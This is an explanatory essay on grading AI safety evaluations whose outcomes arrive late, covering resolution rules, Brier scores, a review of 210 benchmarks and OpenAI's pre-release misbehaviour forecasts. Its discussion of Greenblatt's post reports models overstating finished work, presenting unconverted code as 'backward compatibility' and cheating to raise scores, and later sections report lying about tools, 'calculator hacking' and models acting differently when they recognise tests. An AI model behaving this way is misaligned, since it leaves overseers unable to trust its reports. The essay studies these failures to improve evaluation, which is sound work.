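# Grading AI safety evaluations when the true outcome arrives late

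## What it means for an outcome to settle whether an AI system failed

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves harmfully, dishonestly or unreliably, usually before people release it or give it more freedom to act. The evaluators give the system tasks, mark each result as a pass or a failure, and report the share of failures.

A mark sometimes records an event that anyone can look up, such as whether a program crashed. Often it records an evaluator's opinion of the output, written down on the day, about an event that is still months away. An evaluator who marks an AI system's investment plan as a failure in March is predicting a loss rather than reporting one she has observed. Both kinds of mark go into the same spreadsheet column, where they are hard to tell apart later.

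The *outcome* is the event or state of the world that settles whether a system's output was a failure. *Resolution* is when the outcome becomes known and someone can record it as a label. The two can fall on different days. For example, a server might go down on a Monday and engineers might trace the cause two weeks later. A *resolution rule*, fixed in advance, specifies what counts as each outcome, who records it, from what source and by what date. A *judge* is a person or language model that grades an output by reading it, with or without a rubric (a written list of grading criteria).

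Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, formalizes the same situation. At the decision time $t_0$, the evaluator has only the evidence available by then, which does not include the outcome $Y$. At a later time $t_1$, a "frozen predicate", a test whose wording nobody may change in the meantime, may reveal $Y$, a stand-in for $Y$, or only that the case is still open. He defines a *checker* as an evaluator that compares an output with a standard that already exists at scoring time, and a *forecaster* as one that issues a provisional estimate to be graded against later events. By these definitions, a judge who reads a six-month plan and marks it "fail" is a forecaster, even if the rubric is worded as a checklist. Manchuliantsau works on ranking start-up strategies, is developing a commercial version of his method, and tested it on only 21 usable cases, but the definitions don't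 depend on the pilot's results.

### Four kinds of task

For grading, it is more useful to divide tasks by when and under what conditions their outcomes arrive than by whether they are easy or hard to verify. Writers on AI often use the second division, which *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, compares to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

Some tasks produce an outcome during the run that settles whether the AI system failed. If an AI system writes code and it fails one of the evaluator's tests, the code does not do what that test requires. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) counts coding among the tasks that are easy to verify because a programmer can compile the code, run it, and apply unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives sudoku as an even clearer case,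 since a puzzle is slow to solve but trivial to check. Passing the tests does not settle that the code is correct, because it may still fail in ways the tests do not check.

Other tasks are *slow-resolving tasks*, whose outcomes become known only after the evaluation has to report a score. Suppose that in January an AI system writes a six-month strategy memo for a manufacturer and forecasts that a competitor will cut its prices before July. A judge in January can only say whether the forecast sounds reasonable, but in July anyone can check it against the competitor's price list.

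Now suppose the same memo proposes that the firm sign a long contract with a new supplier, and the board rejects the proposal. No one can observe in July, or at any later date, whether the contract would have paid off, because that outcome could exist only if the firm followed the advice. Since one memo can contain both a forecast that can be checked later and a recommendation that can't, it is safer to classify each claim in an output separately than to classify the output as a whole.

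Finally, some questions never settle in a useful time. The standard example is the worth of a research agenda, a programme of connected questions that may occupy a group for years. Ten years on, specialists may still disagree about whether the agenda was good, partly because they disagree about what would count as success. Many questions in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, are like this. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that at least some forms of alignment research might be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers to having no way to obtain ground truth, the correct label rather than someone's estimate of it. This difficulty mostly goes away when a person can see whether something is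 wrong by reading a transcript.

An outcome that is expensive to check is different from one that hasn't happened yet. A line-by-line security audit might take an expert three weeks, but the flaws it would find are already in the code, whereas no budget can reveal July's prices in January. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* wanted to separate expensive checks from the other hard cases for a related reason, expecting AI to take over expensive-to-verify work much sooner.

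### The exchange of April 2026

In April 2026, a reply to a post by Ryan Greenblatt plainly distinguished work whose success or failure will become clear with time from work where it won't. The post was *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt complained that AI models make their work look better than it is. They skip the awkward parts of a large task and report it finished, or mention a serious problem only in passing. He found this mostly on big, difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check.

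One of his cases shows that passing tests may not settle whether a model did what it was asked. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code, which had not changed. In its summary, the model presented the leftover old code as a feature, "backward compatibility".

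As an obvious remedy, Greenblatt instructed a second copy of the model to review the first one's work critically. This helped in fairly simple cases, but he found that reviewers' assessments of quality could be "surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress", partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better despite getting less done. Reviewers also missed much more cheating when he had not told them to look for it. In one instance, he had several runs compete to raise a score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One run had scored so well because it had blatantly cheated, but the merging model did not point this out clearly. It acknowledged the cheating immediately when he asked, but by then he had wasted time tuning the combined result.

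Greenblatt says his account rests mostly on his own use of two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on impressions he gathered from other people. He also says he uses the models unusually, on very hard tasks and for long stretches without supervision, which probably makes the trouble both more common and more visible. His evidence is a heavy user's observations rather than a measured correlation, and researchers have measured the weaknesses of judges under better-controlled conditions. In the discussion under the post, an employee of an AI company wrote that the behaviour was familiar but seemed more frequent in Greenblatt's use than in most, and raised their estimate of how misaligned the models were. Another commenter found that Opus 4.7, which came out within days of the post, had improved on some of the faults, particularly doing only part of the job, so the frequencies Greenblatt describes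 may well be out of date.

The explanation is also disputed. Greenblatt mainly blames training in which the graders of hard-to-check tasks reward the wrong things. If a grader cannot tell success from the appearance of success, training cannot favour real success. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* shares the complaint but describes the behaviour as closer to a reflex than to the pursuit of reward. The dispute changes little for someone assigning labels, since work that looks finished but isn't will fool a judge whatever produced it.

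Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and where checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* replied that much of what people call hard to check is only "hard to check now". A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate at first becomes much easier to evaluate after six months. Forecasts also resolve with time, and it becomes clear whether code works in production. AI companies already receive some of this late evidence, including user complaints weeks afterwards, and could ask for more. The commenter distinguished these cases from questions that stay open, such as whether an alignment agenda is any good or whether a claim about a model's inner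 workings is conceptually sound. Another month does not help answer these, and two more years often don't either. In the commenter's view, the safety work that Greenblatt most fears handing over to AI is mainly of this second kind.

The reply seems right about forecasts but a little too optimistic about memos. It relies on "downstream decisions" to show whether the reasoning held up, which works only for options that somebody took. The supplier contract that the board turned down doesn't fit into a two-way split. A badly argued memo can also contain a forecast that comes true, so a single resolved outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, and an evaluator needs many of them. If developers train on late outcomes, a model might learn to tamper with the result that will determine its reward, a possibility Greenblatt also raises.

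### A software reviewer with 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent, meaning a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to review 1,000 proposed changes to the software behind its payments service. The agent approves 800, which go live, and rejects 200, which don't. The agent fails if a change it approved causes an outage within 180 days.

The company needs a resolution rule to make that last sentence usable. A simple rule would define an outage as an entry in the company's incident log, start the 180 days when a change goes live, and give a team independent of the agent's developers a fixed deadline to decide which change caused each outage.

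This job includes all four kinds of task. The company learns whether a change passes its automated tests while the agent is still reviewing it. Within the following 180 days, it learns whether each of the 800 approved changes causes an outage. As long as the company goes along with the agent's rejections, nobody will observe whether the 200 rejected changes would have caused outages. In ten years, it may still be a matter of opinion whether the agent's decisions left the service with a sounder overall design than another reviewer's would have.

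The 180-day window has a counterpart in real research on models that flag faulty software changes as programmers submit them. Engineers who build these models also have to wait for their labels, a delay they call *verification latency*. Cabral, Minku and colleagues studied ten open-source projects in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2019) and found faults that took up to 11.5 years to come to light. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes their finding that the median delay was typically close to 90 days or shorter, and adopts their view that 90 days is a reasonable time to wait before calling a change clean. A 180-day window is twice as long, and outages probably come to light sooner than the average bug, but some faults will still surface after the window closes, in changes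 the rule has already counted as successes.

Getting a definite answer requires asking a narrower question. People may still disagree after a decade about whether a change to a system was sound. If the question is whether the change caused an outage within 180 days, the team can answer it when that period ends, allowing some time to trace the cause.

Failure labels can also arrive sooner than success labels. *IRJIT* (2022) describes how a change is labeled early if someone quickly finds a defect in it, but is labeled clean only after the full waiting time, and may still turn out to be faulty later. In the payments example, an outage on day 3 can settle a case as a failure that week, but no case can settle as a success before day 180, so every case settled by day 60 is a failure.

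### The Brier score

So far the agent only approves or rejects. Suppose it also states, for each change it approves, the probability of an outage within 180 days. Once the outcomes are in, the evaluator can grade those probabilities with the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

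$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability stated for case $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome and $N$ is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means every prediction was certain and wrong. The following example uses three approved changes, again with illustrative numbers.

| Change | Stated probability of an outage | Outage within 180 days? | Squared difference |
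|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | No | (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 |
| B | 0.10 | No | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0100 |
| C | 0.30 | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.4900 |

The squared differences add up to 0.5004, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.167. Nearly all of the score comes from change C, where the agent thought an outage was unlikely but one happened. An agent that stated 0.5 for every change would have scored 0.25, and one that always stated 0 would have scored about 0.333.

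The score rewards honest estimates. If the true probability of an outage is $q$ and the agent states $p$, its expected score on that case is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The agent can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so the agent gains nothing on average by reporting a probability higher or lower than its actual estimate.

When events are rare, though, an agent can get a score that looks good without telling dangerous changes from harmless ones. If 2% of changes cause outages, an agent that gives every change a 0.02 probability of causing one will score about 0.0196. An evaluator should therefore always report what that constant forecast would have scored on the same cases.

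The Brier score also doesn't cover everything a company would want to know about its reviewer. Manchuliantsau separates ranking, calibration and decision utility. An agent ranks well if it gives higher probabilities to the changes that later cause outages than to those that don't. It is calibrated if, for example, outages follow about 10% of the changes it gave a 10% probability. An agent can rank well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it states 5% wherever the true rate is 15%. Decision utility is whether the company is better off for having acted on the agent's reviews. To measure it, the company would need to know what would have happened to the same 1,000 changes under a different reviewer.

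## How to check what an evaluation's failure labels rest on

To separate the failures that someone observed from those that a grader only predicts, an evaluator can take the failure categories one at a time, a category being a ground for marking a fail, such as "caused an outage" or "misled the user". For each category she writes down:

1. what "fail" means, as a sentence about the world that could turn out to be false;
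2. the event that would show whether the sentence is true;
3. when that event becomes visible, and to whom;
4. what the grader looks at instead;
5. what evidence connects the thing the grader looks at with the event.

People tend to skip the sentence in step 1, and it can be wrong even when the event is easy to observe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles. A model solves a puzzle by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag, so no judge is needed. When AISI reviewed the 6,390 transcripts, it found that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The model had filled those attempts with variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically entered through the tool for submitting flags. These attempts showed that the model did not submit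 the flag, but they could not show that it was unable to solve the puzzle, which is what most readers take a low score to mean. AISI acknowledged this limitation.

Step 3 needs to state who will observe the outcome as well as when. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally can't see real user conversations, which are often the most informative evidence about how a model behaves in use. An outsider who plans to check a label "after release" may be relying on an event that only the developer will observe.

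For step 5, the best evidence is a set of earlier cases that have both a grade and an outcome. If the payments company kept a judge's grades for last year's changes, it can count how many of the changes the judge marked as dangerous later caused outages. Agreement between two judges is much weaker evidence, because both may be reacting to the same misleading feature of the text.

The evaluator then reports how many failures rest on each kind of evidence. As an illustration, suppose the payments company has a judge read the agent's 1,000 reviews on the day the agent finishes, and the resulting report lists 120 failures, at most one per review.

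| Ground for the "fail" | Failures | What it rests on that day |
|---|---|---|
| The agent approved a change that had failed an automated test | 30 | The test log |
| The agent said it had run tests that it had not run | 10 | The log of the agent's actions |
| The agent approved a change that the judge expects to cause an outage | 60 | A forecast, which the incident log can settle after 180 days |
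| The agent rejected a change that the judge considers harmless | 20 | An opinion, which nothing will settle while the rejection stands |

The headline failure rate is 12%. Only a third of those failure labels describe something that someone observed. Half are forecasts, and a sixth are opinions about changes that never went live. The judge's passes need the same breakdown, since "this change is fine" is also a forecast.

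### Four evaluations put through the check

In tests of dangerous abilities, the worrying result is success, so the label to check is "can do it" rather than "failed". AISI built one such test, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. The model must move across several machines and take sensitive data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps in 9 milestones, with a score based on the milestones the model reaches. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

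According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. These outcomes were settled during the run, so later events can't change them.

The ten runs settle only a fairly narrow claim, however. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. The evaluator has to write down the claim first, because runs that settle that claim may leave a more alarming one open.

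The other three evaluations rest on different evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it would misbehave in use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers.

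| Evaluation | What the label states | Event that would settle it | Who sees it, and when | What the grader looks at | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, AISI | The model can complete this attack on this network | The model gets the data out | AISI, during the run | The milestones the model reaches | The last milestone is the event |
| Misbehaviour forecast, Williams and colleagues | The released model will misbehave in a given way at a given rate | The model's behaviour with real users | The developer, after release | The model's replies in replayed conversations | A comparison of forecast and later rates, with the same AI grader labelling both |
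| Biology trial, Hong and colleagues | Access to language models helps novices complete the core laboratory tasks | A higher completion rate in the group with access | Staff who don't know which group a sample came from, within eight weeks | Cell counts, DNA sequences and other measurements | Direct for these tasks, untested for a real attack |
| Research judgement, Baig and colleagues | The model preferred the worse proposal | The results of both proposals, if someone carried them out | Nobody, within the benchmark | The proposal an experienced researcher preferred | About 77% estimated agreement with other researchers, no comparison with results |

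The same AI grader labels the replayed conversations and the real ones, so a close match between the forecast and the real results shows only that the developer can predict the grader's labels. If the grader misjudges what counts as deceiving a user, it will do so in both sets, and the match will look just as good.

For research proposals, the difficulty already appears at step 2. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. A "wrong" answer on their test means the model disagreed with a researcher, and either might be mistaken about which proposal would have produced better research.

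### The review of 210 benchmarks

The check is necessary because few safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks, each with a scoring rule) compare their scores with events in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found this when they reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints and papers from the main machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences for "benchmark" alongside words such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They read the abstracts, kept the papers that introduced a safety benchmark, and coded them in batches. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to make sure. A second author cross-checked each coder's work, and the two resolved disagreements by discussion. The team asks readers to treat the exact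 counts as indicative. That seems right, since finding no new patterns is a good reason to stop looking for them but doesn't make the percentages precise.

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of outputs that pass or fail. Only 79 (38%) explicitly ground their definitions or measurements in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Thirty-six distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

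Neither of the first two percentages measures how many benchmarks would fail the check. A pass/fail proportion is sound if each fail is a program that crashed, and a benchmark can take its definition of harm from a regulation without having any evidence that anyone came to harm. The team's more relevant finding, for which it gives no count, is that benchmarks often report how much their scores vary, but hardly any calibrate those scores against outcomes in the field. The scores are typically based on the judgments of an automated labeller or a language model. The team names one notable exception, MEDFAIR, which links fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance. It concludes that uncalibrated numbers "fail to track real-world harm", which goes slightly too far, because the numbers may track harm quite well even though nobody can tell without calibration.

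As a partial remedy, they multiply the share of test prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of the test prompts about hate and 80.6% of those about sexual content. On this measure it did about four times worse on sexual content. Sexual requests are also far more common in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, at 5.93% against 0.14%. The products are about 0.0115 and 0.00007, so the gap in exposure is more than 160-fold. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual and violent content.)

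This calculation makes a score more realistic by estimating how often users would receive the content, but it doesn't measure what happens to them afterwards. The team's own demonstration benchmark, on mental-health conversations with American teenagers, has a similar limit. A language model graded the replies, matching an expert's label on 77% of 30 sampled items, and the team states that the results don't estimate observed clinical outcomes. If a team that set out to fix the problem couldn't measure outcomes, it is unreasonable to expect every benchmark to do so. A benchmark can still disclose which of its labels are based on outcomes.

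### Failures of conduct

Some failures don't depend on any later event. If the payments agent reports that it ran the full set of tests when it ran none, it has already failed, even if the change works without trouble for ten years. This is a *failure of conduct*, because the act itself is the failure, whereas an outage is a *failure of result*, which depends on what happens afterwards. Williams and colleagues describe a real failure of conduct that they call "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. Whether the model misled the user doesn't depend on whether the sum was correct.

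The objection is correct, and the check can accommodate it. For a failure of conduct, the event in step 2 is the act, which has already happened by the time anyone grades it, so the user of the check only needs to ask whether the grader can see it. A grader can tell from a log whether the agent ran the tests. Deliberate deception is harder to establish because it depends on intent, which graders often look for in the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues think this generally works today but warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

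People make mistakes when they read labels about conduct as evidence about results. For example, counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests can't establish that a model that refuses twice as often causes half as much harm. Some categories also mix conduct and results. A judge who marks a review as "reckless" may mean that the agent skipped a required step or that the change will break something. She should have to say which, because anyone can check the log for a skipped step today, but confirming that the change breaks something requires watching what happens over the next 180 days.

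### The noise in a single outcome

A second objection is that outcomes are unfair. Suppose that holding back a certain kind of change costs the company \$5,000, that an outage costs \$100,000, and that 2% of such changes cause one. Approving a change then costs \$2,000 on average, so the agent ought to approve it. One approval in fifty will nevertheless end in an outage, and the agent will get a failure for a sound decision. Over 800 approvals, that comes to about 16 failures. An agent that approves changes without reading them will meanwhile get away with it most of the time. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

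This is a good reason not to judge a decision by one outcome, but the problem shrinks as outcomes accumulate. Suppose a worse agent's approvals cause outages 3% of the time, and outages are independent. If each agent approves 100 changes, the worse agent has about a 41% chance of causing no more outages than the better one. With 800 approvals each, the chance falls to about 11%. Stated probabilities also help, because an honest estimate of 2% tends to earn a better Brier score over many cases than a dishonest one. A separate conduct category for skipped steps can be used to record careless approvals that happened to turn out well.

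Even a carefully measured outcome can leave much uncertain. In the biology trial of Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 novices with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. So few people finished that, by the team's calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

It is usually better to keep the noisy outcome, report its uncertainty, and show a judge's grades separately than to replace the outcome with those grades, even though they would probably have looked steadier. More cases reduce random noise, but they don't correct a judge who consistently mistakes confident writing for competent work.

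### Harms that nobody should wait for

The strongest objection to a rule that only observed outcomes count is that it would be dangerous when the outcome could be a catastrophe. Nobody should release a model to find out whether it helps someone build a biological weapon.

The check has no such rule. It requires the evaluator to name the event, which she can do without waiting for it, and naming it shows how far the available evidence is from the harm she cares about. In practice, evaluators use a safe stand-in task, as in the biology trial, and then argue from it to the danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose testing part of that argument. They would describe tasks along several dimensions, measure how similar they are, and require a stand-in to predict performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it for less similar ones. Their example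 of a threshold is an out-of-sample $R^2$ above 0.25, meaning the stand-in accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction.

That is a modest standard. Researchers can validate a stand-in only against other tasks that are safe to run, so the most important step, from safe tasks to dangerous ones, remains untested. Even good work on stand-ins therefore leaves a category such as "would help a novice build a weapon" unsettled.

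Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase in a person's ability. By that standard, the biology trial was more informative than its few completions suggest. Its 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the models helped or hindered people, but it does count against a fivefold effect, at least for those tasks and the models of mid-2025.

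For very rare failures, running more ordinary tests may not help much. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is a little under 10%, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the failure can't happen.

A developer can still act on a forecast, and with harms this large it often should. The report should then record the harm as a prediction that led the developer to hold the model back, not as an observed failure. If nobody releases the model, later evaluators will have no outcomes that could show whether the caution was necessary, as with the payments agent's 200 rejected changes.

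### What a category that fails the check can still claim

A category fails the check if nobody has seen the event and nothing connects the grader's evidence to it. Its labels may still be useful if the evaluator presents them only as the grader's judgments. For example, the evaluator can report that "the judge, using this rubric, marked 60 of the 800 approved changes as likely to cause an outage." Someone else can repeat the measurement if the evaluator records the exact judge model, instructions and settings.

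The company can also use the 60 labels to choose which changes an engineer should recheck. A mistaken label wastes an hour of the engineer's time, so the labels only need to be better than picking changes at random. If the same judge grades two agents, the company learns which one the judge rates higher, although it should check whether that agent just writes more persuasive reviews. One clear transcript can show that a behaviour occurs, even if nobody knows how often.

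The category doesn't give a probability of harm. Yu and colleagues recommend terms such as "observed frequency" for benchmark results, to discourage readers from treating them as probabilities. They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, which is harder to accept. Test designers often choose prompts because they provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. Yu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of the test prompts about hate, which they calculated corresponded to about 7 in every 100,000 user queries.

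Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is suitably cautious in describing evaluations like Petri, the company's automated tool for probing how models behave, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". The payments company can go further and later check each of its 60 predicted outages against the incident log, provided that nobody changes the forecasts or the resolution rule in the meantime.

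## Freezing the answer and waiting for the outcome

The most direct way to grade a slow-resolving task is to store the system's answer before anyone knows the outcome, wait, and compare the two. This is *prospective grading*. The system can't have memorised an outcome that doesn't exist yet, and the evaluator can't adjust the question to suit the result. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, the prompt and the output. The evaluator stores the exact model version, its settings and tools, the prompt and the full answer, with a time stamp, somewhere that neither she nor the developer can edit.
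2. Turn the free text into dated claims, each with a probability.
3. Write a resolution rule for each claim, including the conditions that make it *void*, meaning that it drops out of the score.
4. Record a baseline forecast for the same claims, made without the system.
5. Wait until the date in the rule.
6. Score the system and the baseline on the same resolved claims, and report how many were void or still open (the open ones need separate treatment, because leaving them out can bias the result).

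Freezing the output is enough if the system gives a single answer, such as a memo. If an agent keeps making decisions during the waiting period, the evaluator also has to keep the agent unchanged, or the final score will reflect a mixture of versions.

### Rewriting a memo so that it can resolve

Suppose the manufacturer's strategy memo contains this sentence: "Rivals are likely to get more aggressive on price this year, and the new supplier should ease our cost pressures." Almost any result would fit it. The table shows it rewritten as two claims, with illustrative numbers.

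| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On 30 June, the main competitor's list price for its standard pump is at least 5% below its price on 2 January | If the firm signs the supplier contract by 31 March, its average cost per casting in June is at least 8% below December's |
| Probability | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Source | The competitor's public price list, which the firm saves on both dates | The firm's paid invoices |
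| Who records it | An analyst who did not work on the memo, by 7 July | The same analyst, by 31 July |
| Void if | The competitor stops selling the pump or publishing its price | The firm does not sign by 31 March |
| Baseline | 0.20, since the competitor made such a cut in 2 of the last 10 half-years | 0.40, since 4 of the last 10 new suppliers delivered such a saving |

The system should supply the thresholds and probabilities itself before the freeze. If the evaluator decides afterwards that "aggressive" means 5%, she is partly grading her own interpretation.

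Organisers of forecasting contests routinely rewrite questions this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* recommends asking whether 2027 will be the warmest year on record in a named NASA temperature series, rather than whether it will be "especially hot".

Claim B is conditional, and it is void because the board rejected the contract. Prediction markets refund the bets in this case, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. Voiding the claim stops the evaluator from counting it as a success or a failure, but it doesn't recover the missing outcome. A system could also avoid being wrong by attaching unlikely conditions to its claims, so a high share of void claims should count against a memo's usefulness.

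Void conditions must not depend on whether the forecast was right. In the payments example, a rule that voided every change engineers later removed would exclude many of the changes that caused outages, because engineers often end an outage by removing the change behind it. The rule also has to settle awkward cases in advance. For example, if two changes go live together and the service fails, it should specify whether to blame both, neither or the one the team thinks more likely.

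### Forecasting how a model will behave after release

OpenAI has used prospective grading on whole models. Williams and colleagues use a deployment simulation to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in real use. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, checks whether the reply shows a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that do is the forecast. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model to measure the actual rate.

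Real conversations have an advantage over invented tests because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat. Each simulation covers a single reply,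 although the team found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues posted their forecasts to a public registry on 6 March 2026, along with the categories, three hypotheses, the scoring rule, the statistical tests and a measurement window from day 7 to day 21 after release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts but changed nothing else in that list. They state that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

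OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the predictions as "pre-registered", but its other term, "outcome-blinded", is more accurate. The real conversations already existed by 20 April, and the safeguard was that nobody had inspected the results. The first registration date is also slightly puzzling, because the paper places it before the release, but the measurement window opened on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. Time zones might explain the difference.

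### How the forecasts compared with the baselines

The table gives five of the 20 forecasts, in marked replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

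The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become much rarer, but they became more common, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test of the team's main hypothesis gave p = 0.66. The average depends heavily on a few common categories. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, the simulation would have the better average, so I read this result as a failure to show an advantage rather than evidence that there is none.

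The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change is, by definition, wrong by at least that factor in all of the first group. Nobody knows before the release which categories will be in that group.

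The other baseline was OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which had led earlier models to misbehave. The simulation's estimates were better in six of the nine categories this baseline covers (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. It also corrected a miscopied rate for fabricated facts, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

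Across the three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored zero and the team counted the tie as an error. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The largest errors seem to come mainly from the simulated environment. When GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations a second time, some rates still differed greatly from those in real use. The team estimates that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. It suspects that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate replies, and has since fixed this.

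Because the same grader labels replies before and after release, the test shows prevalence, meaning how often the grader marks a reply, but not how much harm those replies cause. The grader marked 39 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for hate, and the test doesn't show how many people, if any, those replies hurt.

The team also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion depends on the audit catching anything that appears at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000. The evidence that it can is one retrospective success, in which the audit picked out calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

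OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a way to extrapolate further. The researchers estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer and found that the risk of the worst queries grew predictably with the number of queries. They then used small samples, such as 900 queries, to forecast the risk in much larger ones, such as 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. The larger samples were also tests, so this doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would be in real use.

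### The check with public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the rate in each category with the rate in real use.

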